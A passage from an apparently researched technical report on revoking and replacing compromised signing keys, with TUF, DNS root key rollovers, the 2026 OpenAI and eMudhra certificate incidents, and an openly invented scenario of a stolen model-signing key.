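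Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina had logged the certificates. Many browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most programs that look up network addresses do not check for this. A malicious CA could have kept the certificates out of the logs, and those programs would still have accepted them if they trusted the CA.

Some developers sign models with a long-lived key and record each signature in a public log. A thief with that key has no reason to add an entry, so watching the log will not reveal the theft unless users' software rejects signatures that are missing from it.

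## Revoking and replacing keys

A developer that discovers its key is compromised must tell every verifier to stop accepting the old key (revocation) and to accept a new one (rotation). Missing the revocation is more dangerous because it causes no error on the server, as with an outdated copy of Sigstore's keys.

### How a verifier learns that a key is bad

Certificates allow four common methods, which differ in how fast they work and how much they depend on a connection:

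| Method | How it works | Delay | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The CA signs a list of certificates it has withdrawn, and verifiers download it | Until the next download | The saved list works until it expires |
| Online status check | The verifier asks the CA about one certificate | Minutes to days, because a signed answer stays valid until it expires | No new answer |
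| Pushed deny list | A software vendor sends its programs a list of what to reject | Until the next update | The old list stays in use, usually without an error |
| Short-lived certificate | The CA stops issuing new certificates to the signer | At most the certificate's remaining lifetime | The verifier needs only a correct clock |

Even with an online check, an attacker who recorded a favourable answer just before the revocation may be able to replay it until it expires. A deny list has the widest reach, since the vendor can use it to block a certificate, a key, a whole CA or the digest of a single model.

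Short-lived certificates work less well for files than for websites. A website has to show a valid certificate at every visit, so an expired one is useless to a thief. A timestamped signature on a model, however, stays valid after the certificate expires. With keyless signing, an intruder who loses access to the login can't make new signatures, but a malicious model they signed within the certificate's ten minutes will pass verification for years unless a deny list blocks it.

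### When no answer arrives

A verifier that gets no answer to a status check must either accept or refuse the certificate. If it accepts, an attacker who controls the network can block the check and use a revoked key. If it refuses, a fault at the CA stops every server that depends on it, and an attacker can cause the same outage deliberately. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, add that many programs read the address of the status service from the certificate itself. A fraudulent CA certificate may therefore be difficult to revoke.

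The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, had an outage of this kind in July 2026. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and DNSSEC, the security extension to DNS, adds signatures to the answers. A record in the zone above authenticates each zone's key. This chain ends at the root zone, whose key every resolver that checks signatures holds as its trust anchor.

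Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) describes how the operator of Albania's .AL domain caused an outage while replacing a key that had not been stolen. At about 14:15 UTC on 3 July, the operator published a new key and withdrew the old one, but the record in the root zone still pointed to the old one. Resolvers that checked signatures had to reject every .AL answer once their saved copies expired, so Albanian banks, media and government services became unreachable through those resolvers.

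Cloudflare switched off the signature check for .AL on its public resolver at 17:15. This made the sites reachable again, but the resolver would also have accepted forged answers. For the first time, Cloudflare attached a code to each affected answer, marking it as unvalidated. The Albanian operator later removed the record from the root zone, which left the whole domain unsigned.

If model servers can't get a current revocation list, they can keep running models already in memory, which don't need a new check. They can check new models against a saved list for a fixed number of days, then refuse to load any more.

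### Revocation in OMS

A bare key used with OMS has no issuer that could revoke it. If the key is compromised, the developer has to announce it, and each user has to remove the key from their own configuration. The same applies to a self-signed certificate.

A company's CA can revoke a signing certificate, but this has no effect unless the verification software checks for revocations. The command in the OMS announcement takes a root certificate but no revocation list, so the company shouldn't assume that the software looks one up by itself. It can test this by revoking a test certificate and then trying to verify a model signed with it. If verification still succeeds, the company needs its own deny list or has to replace the root certificate on its servers.

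If an attacker takes over an account used for keyless signing, users have to stop accepting that account's identity, or accept it only for signatures from before the takeover. If one of Sigstore's own keys is compromised, Sigstore can withdraw it through The Update Framework (TUF), which delivers those keys to users' programs.

### The four roles in TUF

A break-in at Fedora, a Linux distribution, in August 2008 shows why revocation needs to be part of the design from the start. An intruder compromised the server that signed Fedora's packages. Staff typed the signing key's passphrase on that server, so the intruder might have captured it. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, and anyone who had stolen the old key could have done the same.

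Around the same time, an intruder got Red Hat's signing system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed its hardware had prevented the intruder from copying the key. But it had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting the key or the signed packages.

Samuel and colleagues designed TUF to survive the loss of some of its keys. They assume that the attacker has stolen at least one key and can answer the client's requests, for instance by running a mirror (a server with a copy of the files). The attacker succeeds if the client installs or keeps anything but the latest genuine version. The client therefore has to check that the files' contents are genuine, that the files are current, and that they belong together. TUF divides these checks among four roles with separate keys, including the snapshot role, which the 2010 paper calls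 "release".

| Role | What it signs | What a thief gains from this role alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of all four roles | Full control, because the thief can name new keys for every role |
| Targets | The digest and length of every file on offer | Nothing at once |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets file | Nothing at once |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot file, which it signs again at short intervals | The power to hide updates for a limited time |

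Suppose a developer distributed its models this way. A server looking for updates would do the following:

1. It downloads any newer root files, so that it knows the current keys.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number.
3. If the timestamp file lists a new snapshot, the server downloads it and compares its digest with the one listed.
4. It checks the targets file against the snapshot in the same way.
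5. It downloads the model and compares its length and digest with those in the targets file.

A thief needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to deliver a malicious model. With only the snapshot and timestamp keys, the thief can still combine files that never belonged together, such as one team's new weights with another team's outdated template.

A stolen targets key can be more dangerous in practice than the table suggests. Many projects let a server sign the snapshot and timestamp files automatically, so a thief who can upload a new targets file will get the other two signed as well. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then have nearly full responsibility for what clients install. The current specification from The Update Framework therefore forbids automated use of keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

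The targets role can also delegate signing to other roles. In a trial with PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, which could sign only that library. A model hub could do the same for each developer. A stolen key would then endanger only one developer's models, and the hub could revoke it without affecting other developers. The trial's snapshot file changed whenever any developer released a new version, but it was only about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, which is negligible compared with a file of weights.

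### Expiry dates and version numbers

An attacker without any keys can still replay old files that the developer signed. For example, a server may have seen version 100 of the timestamp file, which leads to a flawed model, before the developer releases a corrected model with version 101.

If the attacker sends version 99, the server rejects it because it has already received a higher version. Version numbers stop a rollback attack only on a machine that has a record of earlier versions. A newly installed server has no such record, so it depends on the expiry dates.

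The attacker can instead keep sending version 100, which is called a freeze attack. The server cannot notice this until that file expires. How long the deception lasts then depends on which keys the attacker has. FINOS's *Tool release metadata v1*, the rules of one project that uses TUF, allows the timestamp file to last up to 24 hours, the snapshot 7 days, the targets file 30 days and the root file 366 days.

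An attacker with no keys can hide the correction for at most a day. An attacker with the timestamp key can renew the timestamp file daily, but the snapshot still expires within a week. If they also have the snapshot key, they can hide the correction for up to 30 days. Expiry works as a revocation even when an attacker blocks messages, because it doesn't require sending one.

Short expiry limits are impractical for an air-gapped server, because someone would have to carry a new timestamp file to it every day. Its administrator will want longer limits and has to accept that a freeze could last longer. Anyone who can turn back the server's clock can make it accept expired files. For the root file, Samuel and colleagues consider an expiry of several years reasonable, because each renewal means taking the most valuable keys out of storage.

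Version numbers also let a thief cause lasting damage. Someone who steals the timestamp key can sign a timestamp file numbered two billion. When the developer replaces the key and signs version 101, a client that accepted the thief's file rejects the new one as out of date. The Update Framework's term for this is a fast-forward attack. In the version of the specification edited by Cappos, Kuppusamy and Lock (2021), the client deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files whenever the keys for either role change, so that the numbering can start again.

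Replacing a compromised key does not protect a client that checks for new keys too late. A discussion on Sigstore's GitHub page describes this problem in cosign, Sigstore's general-purpose signing program. If cosign had a saved timestamp file that was still valid, it did not check for a new root file, so it missed the replacement of a compromised key until the saved file expired. Checking for a new root file at the start of every update avoids this delay.

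### Replacing the root keys

The root file also lists the root role's own keys, which lets the keyholders replace them. A new root file needs signatures from a threshold of the old keys, to show that the previous keyholders approved the change, and from a threshold of the new keys, to show that their holders have working private keys. Without the second requirement, a typing error could lock everybody out.

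Take a developer whose root file, version 4, lists keys A, B, C, D and E and requires three signatures. A thief has copied A and B. The developer recovers as follows:

1. It generates two new keys, F and G.
2. It writes version 5, which lists C, D, E, F and G and again requires three signatures.
3. The holders of C, D and E sign it. Their signatures meet the old threshold and the new one, because all three keys are on both lists.
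4. Each client checks version 5 against both lists, saves it, and from then on ignores signatures from A and B.

The thief cannot stop this or imitate it, because two signatures are below the threshold. At worst, they can hide version 5 from a client until the client's other files expire.

A server that was switched off for a year may still have version 2. It has to fetch version 3, check it against version 2, and repeat this for each version up to 5. It can't skip straight to version 5 because version 2 might not list any of the keys that signed it. Only the last file in the chain has to be unexpired. The TUF mailing-list discussion *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)* mentions that this is slightly inefficient, since clients have to download every version even if the keys did not change.

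Retired keys remain dangerous to such a server. If a thief later finds three keys from version 2 in an old backup, they can sign a false version 3, and a server that still has version 2 will accept it. The developer must therefore destroy old root keys, not just stop using them.

If the thief has copied three of the current keys, the scheme fails. The thief can sign their own version 5, listing their own keys, and it will pass every check. The developer still has its five keys and can also sign a version 5, so two valid files can have the same number. Each client follows whichever reaches it first and then rejects the other side's files. Another signature can't show which file is genuine, because both sides can produce it. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the developer then needs another trusted channel to deliver a new root file.

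TUF doesn't require more than one root key. *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*, a Foundries.io documentation page, gives a default threshold of one signature for the root role and two for files sent to production devices. With that default, a single stolen root key can compromise the whole system. Losing a targets key is less serious because a customer who still has the root key can generate a new one, according to the company's *Offline Factory TUF Keys*.

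### How many keys to require

With $n$ keys and a threshold of $t$, a forger has to steal $t$ keys. The owner is locked out after losing $n - t + 1$ keys, because fewer than $t$ are left. Raising the threshold makes forgery harder, but it also means the owner can lose fewer keys before being locked out.

If each key has the same probability $p$ of theft before the next rotation, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least $t$ keys is

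$$P = \sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For a 3-of-5 scheme with $p = 0.05$, the terms for three, four and five stolen keys are 0.001128, 0.000030 and 0.0000003, which add up to about 0.12%. The next table also assumes a separate 5% risk that the owner loses each key, for example through a broken device or a forgotten password:

| Scheme | Thefts needed to forge | Chance of forgery | Losses that lock the owner out | Chance of lock-out |
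|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 0.25% | 1 | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.73% | 2 | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.26% |

Samuel and colleagues suggest 2-of-2 signing as a minimum for small projects. Compared with a single key, it cuts the risk of forgery by a factor of twenty but almost doubles the risk of lock-out. Adding a third key, kept in a safe, would be a cheap improvement.

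The 5% is an assumption, and the assumption that keys are compromised independently is much more doubtful. Samuel and colleagues point out that five keys in one password manager are only as secure as a single key. The same goes for keys on five hardware devices with the same flaw, or keys whose holders would all believe the same forged email from their director.

Even a small shared risk can make forgery much more likely. Suppose each key still has a 5% risk of theft, but one percentage point of that comes from a single event that exposes all five, such as a burglary at the office that holds the backups. The chance of forgery in the 3-of-5 scheme rises from 0.12% to about 1.06%, almost entirely because of the shared event. Requiring all five signatures would still leave a risk of 1%. Beyond the first few keys, keeping them separate therefore helps a developer more than adding new ones.

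Keeping keys separate means using different people, places, devices and passwords. Samuel and colleagues also recommend different types of key from different software libraries, because a faulty random number generator would weaken every key it produced. Their own program supported only one key type at the time.

Lock-outs can also have a shared cause. The DNS root's operators use their key in ceremonies that people normally attend in person. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that the pandemic forced the operators to switch to remote attendance in 2021 and delayed the key's replacement.

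### Planned and emergency rotation

The DNS root key is one of the most widely installed trust anchors on the internet. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, has replaced it twice, in 2018 and October 2026. Both replacements were planned, and nobody had stolen the key.

The operators first add the new key to the root zone and sign it with the old key, which resolvers already trust. A resolver that supports automatic updates trusts the new key 30 days after first receiving it, provided the signatures remain valid throughout. The delay gives the operators a chance to notice a false replacement key. Later the operators start signing with the new key, and finally they publish the old key marked as revoked.

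ICANN had scheduled the first change for October 2017. In the months before, some resolvers reported which keys they trusted, and the reports were alarming and confusing. Wessels and Arends write that some resolvers listed keys that had never been used for the root, while others appeared to have the new key in one report and only the old one in the next. ICANN postponed the change by a year and, in that time, contacted software developers who had not added the new key to their programs and operators whose resolvers apparently lacked it.

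The replacement took place on 11 October 2018 with little disruption. APNIC Labs, a research group that measured its effects, quotes ICANN as having heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time. APNIC Labs thought this claim might be worth investigating further with other data.

The second replacement had even more preparation. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the operators generated the key in April 2024, added it to the root zone in January 2025, and switched to it on 11 October 2026. About 500 days after publication, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one.

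JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the key change went as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* gives two examples from user forums. Mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so messages went undelivered, and an ASUS router's firmware had only the old key.

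A TUF client could have caught up in both cases by stepping through the missing root files. A resolver without automatic updates needs new software or a manual change. DNS-OARC's *Root KSK Rollover 2026* lists one popular resolver, PowerDNS Recursor, that has the key built in and does not update it automatically.

An emergency would have removed everything that made these changes smooth:

| | Planned rotation of the DNS root key | Emergency after a theft |
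|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | 21 months between publication and use in the second change | Every day of preparation is another day for the thief |
| Worrying measurements | ICANN postponed the first change by a year | Postponement leaves the stolen key in use |
| Signature of the old key on the new one | Good evidence | The thief can make one too |
| Return to the old key if something breaks | Possible until its revocation | Unsafe |

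The successful root key replacement in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that an emergency replacement would succeed. It does show that the replacement process works, and that operators can find many unprepared systems in advance if they have time to look. Regular replacement gives them practice. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the key's intended lifetime as about five years, but both keys so far have served for about eight.

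Revocation also takes far longer than scheduled to reach everyone. ICANN revoked the first root key in 2019, yet Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had it in July 2026. The second key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. Until every verifier has dropped an old key, its owner must guard or destroy the matching private key. The operators plan to delete the second key in April 2027.

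### Spare keys

A spare key that verifiers already trust removes most of the delay in replacing a stolen key. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) announced a standby period of nearly two years for the new root key. From February 2025, most resolvers with automatic updates trusted the new key, although it was not yet signing anything. If somebody had stolen the old key in that period, the operators could have switched without waiting 30 days for resolvers to accept a successor. A model developer can get the same benefit by distributing two public keys from the start.

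The main argument against this is that a verifier which accepts either key gives a thief two targets. If each key has an independent 5% risk, the chance of forgery rises from 5% to 9.75%, while the chance of losing every key falls from 5% to 0.25%. The real increase in forgery risk should be smaller, because an offline spare is harder to steal than a key in daily use. But if the developer keeps the spare in the same safe as the backup of the main key, one burglary exposes both keys and leaves the developer without a safe replacement.

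Thresholds improve this trade-off. On the same assumptions, a 3-of-3 scheme has a 0.01% chance of forgery and a 14.3% chance of lock-out. Adding two spare keys makes it a 3-of-5 scheme, which raises the chance of forgery about ninefold, to 0.12%, but cuts the chance of lock-out to 0.12%.

A spare key can also become outdated before it is used. The DNS root's operators generated a new key in 2023, but the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware that protected it. Because the key would have stayed in use longer than the hardware, the operators retired the key before it signed the root zone and generated the 2024 key on a different vendor's hardware. A spare's algorithm can become obsolete too. Distributing only a digest of the spare's public key until the developer needs it would reduce the risk from quantum computers, but an attacker could still use one to work out the private key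 once the developer publishes the full public key.

A developer with a spare key has to test it from time to time by signing something harmless, and replace it before the hardware or the algorithm becomes obsolete. The next DNS root key will use elliptic curves instead of RSA. Under IANA's schedule, the operators will generate it on 30 April 2027, in the same ceremony in which they introduce six new hardware devices.

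## How three certificate failures of 2026 were repaired

The certificates in these three cases authenticated desktop apps and websites, not model weights. They are still the closest evidence, because nobody has documented the theft and replacement of a model-signing key. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, twice had to replace keys used to authenticate files on its users' machines, and a model developer would face the same task. The Indian certificate authority eMudhra instead needed other companies to block its bad certificates in software they controlled.

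### A malicious package in OpenAI's signing workflow

On 31 March 2026, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. The certificate itself is public, so the danger was that its private key might have been exposed.

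OpenAI traced the incident to two settings. The workflow used a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it could install a release before anyone had time to examine it.

OpenAI thought the malware had probably not taken the key, based on when the malicious code ran, when the workflow supplied the certificate, and the order of the steps in the job. Presumably the code ran before the key was available, but OpenAI did not publish the timings, so outsiders cannot check this. OpenAI still treated the certificate as compromised.

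The repair relied on notarisation, a second check that Apple applies to Mac software. The developer submits a signed app to Apple, and macOS by default blocks a downloaded app that lacks Apple's approval. OpenAI took the following steps:

1. It released new versions of its apps with a new certificate.
2. It worked with Apple to stop new notarisations of software signed with the old certificate.
3. It reviewed every past notarisation under that certificate and found none that it had not expected. It also checked its published apps for unauthorised changes.
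4. On 10 April it told users to update, and set 8 May as the date for revoking the old certificate completely.

The review in step 3 could find only software submitted to Apple, so it would have missed any program that a thief had signed but not submitted. macOS would have blocked such a program unless the user overrode the warning.

### The second exposure in May

The TanStack attack came on 11 May, three days after the revocation date. Its malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and then some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had taken a limited amount of credential material from those repositories. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products, and the company listed its Android signing key as affected.

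OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the users' sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the deployment of new code. It then replaced its signing certificates again. Mac users, including those who had already updated their apps in April, had until 12 June to install new versions. Users on Windows and iOS did not have to do anything.

Since April, OpenAI had tightened the protection of credentials in its build pipeline and begun to introduce a minimum age for new packages, along with software that checks where packages come from. But it was introducing these controls in phases, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

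The minimum age was probably the more useful of the two package controls. An outside researcher reported the TanStack packages within half an hour of the last malicious upload, so a waiting period of one day should have been enough. Checking provenance might not have helped, because the malicious packages reportedly had valid provenance records.

### Was a month too long to wait?

OpenAI left the old macOS certificate valid for about a month after each announcement. Revoking it immediately could have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. The delay let users update from inside the app, which is safer than searching for an installer when a thief might be offering fake ones.

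However, a thief with the key could have kept signing malware until the planned revocation, which was 38 days after the attack in the first case and 32 in the second. Stopping notarisation reduced the danger considerably, but users can override the block, and a fake installer can include instructions for doing so. OpenAI promised to revoke earlier if it found signs of misuse, but that would have helped only after somebody had noticed an attack.

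The delay was reasonable in April because theft seemed unlikely and Apple's check remained in place. The case for delay was weaker in May, because the attackers had taken some credentials and OpenAI gave no reason comparable to April's timings to think the signing keys were not among them. OpenAI also explained the delay only for macOS, so it is hard to judge how well Windows users were protected in the meantime.

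Model developers generally have no equivalent of Apple's notarisation, so a month's delay after the theft of a model-signing key would be much harder to justify.

### eMudhra's one-byte keys

eMudhra sold website certificates under the brand emSign, and the major browsers and operating systems trusted its roots. On 30 April 2025 it generated 16 keys for intermediate CAs. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* quotes the company's incident report on what went wrong. eMudhra created the keys in one manufacturer's hardware modules and planned to move them to another's for a new site in the United States. Its staff wrote their own script for the transfer and switched off a certified security mode on the original module. One line of the script kept only the first byte of each elliptic-curve private key.

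The keys were for P-384, a standard elliptic curve. A private key on this curve is a random number $d$ of up to 384 bits, and the public key is a point

$$Q = dG$$

where $G$ is a fixed point that everybody knows. Calculating $Q$ from $d$ is quick, but there is no known practical way to find a random $d$ from $Q$ with existing computers. The script in effect replaced $d$ with

$$d' = \left\lfloor \frac{d}{2^{376}} \right\rfloor$$

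which is always below 256. An attacker can calculate $G$, $2G$, $3G$ and so on up to $255G$, and stop when the result matches the public key in the certificate.

The script left eMudhra with a strong set of keys and a weak set. The sets had similar labels, and staff picked the weak keys when they prepared the certificates, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). Eight intermediates got weak keys, six for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and two for code signing. OKDIARIO's *La clave secreta era el número 4* (2026), citing an analysis by Cloudflare, lists the private keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all of them on his laptop in less than a second.

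The certificates were public for over 17 months and passed two cycles of audits. eMudhra's report acknowledges that nobody tested the strength of the keys during the ceremony or compared the certified keys with the ones originally generated. It adds that the industry's rules for CAs did not require such a check. A truncated private key gives a different public key, so comparing the public keys would have exposed the error in moments.

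eMudhra may have received a warning within weeks. In June 2025, Sectigo, another CA, told eMudhra that the signatures on the revocation lists of six intermediates did not verify. According to eMudhra's report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), the browser maker's public bug tracker, the message was quarantined by mistake. In a separate report on Mozilla Bugzilla, eMudhra blamed the faulty signatures on an incorrect key configuration. This would be expected if eMudhra had signed the lists with the strong keys while the certificates contained the weak ones. The number of intermediates, the type of key and the date all fit, but the connection is an inference.

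### From the report to the first blocks

A researcher known as Wayne found the weak keys on 17 October 2026 while checking a public database of CA certificates. He signed the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" with each of the eight keys and sent it to eMudhra and the four companies that run the main root programmes, which decide which CAs their products trust. Anyone could verify those signatures with the public keys in the certificates, so nobody had to investigate whether the keys were compromised.

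The times below for Chrome and Firefox come from Mozilla's public statement, as OKDIARIO reports it. The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* gives the later dates for Apple, Android and Microsoft.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 | Chrome's team receives the report |
| 17 October, 19:45 | Chrome publishes its block |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives its report |
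| 17 October, 22:59 | Mozilla completes its block in Firefox |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes all eight certificates |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them, and Google does the same on Android |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them, and Mozilla makes the incident public |

Chrome took 100 minutes to block the eMudhra certificates, and Firefox took just under three hours. Each browser regularly fetches a deny list from its maker, so users did not have to install an update or restart the program. eMudhra revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the report, after both browsers had blocked them.

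Sectigo had cross-signed all eight intermediates in May 2025, which complicated the repair. In cross-signing, a second CA issues its own certificate for a key that already has one. Software that rejected only the path through eMudhra's root could still accept the same weak key through Sectigo's. A deny list of keys blocks both paths. The New Indian Express' *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026) explains that Google blocked the keys themselves in Chrome.

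Current browsers had some protection even before the block. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* notes that recent versions of Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject website certificates that are missing from the public logs. Google found no logged certificates from the six TLS intermediates, so those browsers would have rejected any that an attacker had forged in secret. Forged certificates might still have worked against other software, and nobody knows whether anyone found the keys before Wayne did.

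### Why Go programs, containers and devices lagged

Most programs other than browsers have no deny list that their maker can update within hours. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* contrasts browser makers, who could block the certificates centrally, with operators who had hundreds of applications to update.

On 20 October, for example, the developers of the Go programming language released versions 1.27.3 and 1.26.10, which contain a deny list for the eight keys, according to Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026). Because a compiled Go program contains its own certificate-checking code, each developer had to rebuild their programs with the new version, and each operator then had to install the rebuilt programs.

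Containers have a similar problem because they can include their own copy of the list of trusted roots. Updating the host machine does not change that copy, so someone has to rebuild the container. Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* lists fixed versions for several such components. Python's widely used certificate package already had a fixed version, while the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, were still working on theirs.

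Even on one computer, some programs could accept the bad certificates while others rejected them. Apple's block covered Safari, Mail and apps that use Apple's certificate checks, but the download tool curl, which comes with macOS, still accepted the certificates because it reads trusted roots from a file and does not look up revocations. Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, suggested deleting both eMudhra's root and Sectigo's from that file, and Apple later removed them in macOS updates. Because programs could differ, Cloudflare warned that a successful browser test did not prove that a background service was safe, and neither did a curl test if the service used a different verifier.

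Cloudflare also measured the lag. It added invisible requests to some of its web pages, including one to a server with a certificate from a weak intermediate, and recorded which visitors' software accepted the certificate. After 50 million tests, it found that most up-to-date browsers rejected the certificate, but many bots and older browsers did not. Cloudflare reports that Android WebView, which displays web pages inside other apps, still accepted it in 30 to 40% of tests. The sample is heavily biased, since it includes only software that runs JavaScript and contains unconfirmed bots. The tests did not cover routers or household devices.

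Those devices may be the hardest to repair. In *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026), the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik warns that millions of older devices could keep trusting the certificates for years, or forever. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thought the clean-up might be harder than the one after Heartbleed, a serious 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library.

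A server that verifies models with a company certificate probably handles revocation more like curl than Chrome, because the OMS command for this doesn't accept a revocation list.

### The two code-signing intermediates

Blocking the certificates in browsers did not protect against misuse of the two code-signing intermediates. An attacker with one of their keys could issue a certificate in a software company's name and use it to sign malware. A victim could receive the file by email or on a USB stick, and the operating system would check the signature when the program started. An attacker with a forged TLS certificate, by contrast, usually has to intercept the victim's connection.

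Microsoft's was the root programme that trusted these two intermediates. TecnoAndroid's *Windows revoca i certificati eMudhra con chiavi compromesse* (2026) describes two separate blocks. The Windows deny list covered all eight intermediates, but the Edge browser's list covered only the TLS certificates. A machine with an updated browser and an outdated Windows list would still have trusted the code-signing pair.

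This mattered most for computers that were offline or had automatic certificate updates switched off. Microsoft released special Windows updates for them on 26 October. According to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11*, administrators had to download these from Microsoft's catalogue because Windows Update did not deliver them.

The search of the public logs was reassuring, but it did not cover code signing either, because those logs record website certificates, so there is less evidence about whether anyone misused these two keys. Because the keys were weak from the start, a timestamp cannot show that an old signature is genuine, and the sensible rule is to reject every signature that depends on either intermediate. This should not affect honest software publishers, because eMudhra says that none of the eight intermediates ever issued a certificate to a customer.

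### Removing the roots

Some software cannot receive the block on the eight intermediates, so Mozilla removed the root that had signed them, emSign ECC Root CA - G3, from the list of trusted roots it supplies to other software. Google scheduled the same change in Chrome for 27 October. Clubic's *Une erreur cryptographique vieille de 18 mois* reports that Microsoft removed six eMudhra roots and a cross-signed certificate from Windows' trust list on 26 October and from Edge's list the next day.

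This disrupted legitimate users much more. The G3 root had also signed intermediates with sound keys, and eMudhra had used those intermediates to issue real certificates to customers. The company estimated that websites would have to replace about 30,000 of these certificates. Cloudflare warned operators not to fix the resulting errors by turning off certificate checks.

eMudhra's older root, G1, at first kept its place in Mozilla's and Google's products. The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports that the company decided on 22 October to leave the public TLS business. In the same month an eMudhra engineer said that the script had not affected the RSA keys, which had taken a different path through the code. The company later withdrew this assurance. It had found that secret parts of the keys had been in the ordinary memory of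 the ceremony's computer during the transfer, outside the protection of the hardware modules. By 13 November it had revoked eight more intermediates.

By then, Google was dissatisfied with eMudhra's answers about how it handled its keys. On 4 November, Google announced that Chrome would by default distrust certificates under the G1 root with timestamps later than 16 November. Google and Mozilla would keep trusting older certificates until they expired, which gave websites time to find another CA. If the timestamps come from the public logs, as in Chrome's earlier removals of CAs, eMudhra cannot backdate a new certificate to avoid the cutoff.

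Microsoft took a stricter approach, announcing it would remove all ten remaining eMudhra roots from Windows, Edge and its Azure cloud starting on 16 November. eMudhra said Apple would stop trusting it on 30 November. Neither date had passed when iTnews reported them.

### How the three repairs compare

| | OpenAI, April | OpenAI, May | eMudhra, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Malicious package in the signing workflow | Malware on two employees' devices, with access to stored keys | Script that shortened private keys to one byte |
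| Time unnoticed | At most 10 days | At most 2 days | Over 17 months |
| Time to block | 38 days to the planned revocation, with an earlier stop on notarisation | 32 days to the planned revocation, with an earlier stop on notarisation | 100 minutes for Chrome, 3 days for Windows, much longer for some other software |
| Who had to act | OpenAI, Apple and every Mac user | OpenAI, the platform companies and every Mac user | Browser and system makers, then developers, administrators and certificate holders |
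| What broke for legitimate users | Old Mac apps lost support and could stop working | The same, a few weeks later | Nothing known from the first blocks, but the G3 removal made about 30,000 certificates need replacement |

The times to block are measured from the attack for OpenAI, but from Wayne's report for eMudhra, because the keys in that case had been unsafe from the start.

OpenAI could have revoked its certificate on the first day, but every installed copy of its Mac apps depended on it. Chrome could block eMudhra's weak intermediates within two hours partly because no customer had a certificate from them. Many websites still used G1, so Google's and Mozilla's root programmes also chose to withdraw trust from it gradually. A developer that signs all its models with one key would face the same choice as OpenAI, since revoking the key would also stop users from verifying any of its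 genuine releases.

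## Restoring trust in deployed models after a compromise

There is no publicly documented theft of a model-signing key, although one could have gone unnoticed or undisclosed. The recovery described here therefore follows an invented incident, but the timings for hashing and downloading models come from real tests.

A developer keeps its signing key on a build server. On day 40 it discovers that an intruder has had access to the server since day 10. The key has signed one base model and twelve derivatives: six quantised copies, five fine-tuned versions and one merge. The developer runs these thirteen models on 400 servers, 40 of which have no network connection. The build server could also write to the storage that holds the models, so the intruder may have altered weights as well as copied the key.

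### Why weights are harder to restore than software

After a compromise, a software company can compare its source code with an older copy, read the differences and rebuild the program, often within hours. A model developer can't do this because a model is what Google (2025) calls an "uninspectable collection of weights". Tests can also miss a small change.

Rebuilding a model means training it again, which took about a month even for the small model OPEN-1B. Most training runs also don't produce exactly the same weights when repeated, so retraining could replace a suspect model but could not show whether the original was clean.

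The developer can't recall a bad file, so it can only get verifiers to reject the file's digest or the key that signed it. Deleting the file from a hub leaves the copies on users' disks, and in Kliukovkin's tests, Kubernetes servers kept packaged models in a local cache after a restart. Even if a base model is clean, its derivatives may not be, because the intruder could have altered any of them separately.

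### The recovery sequence

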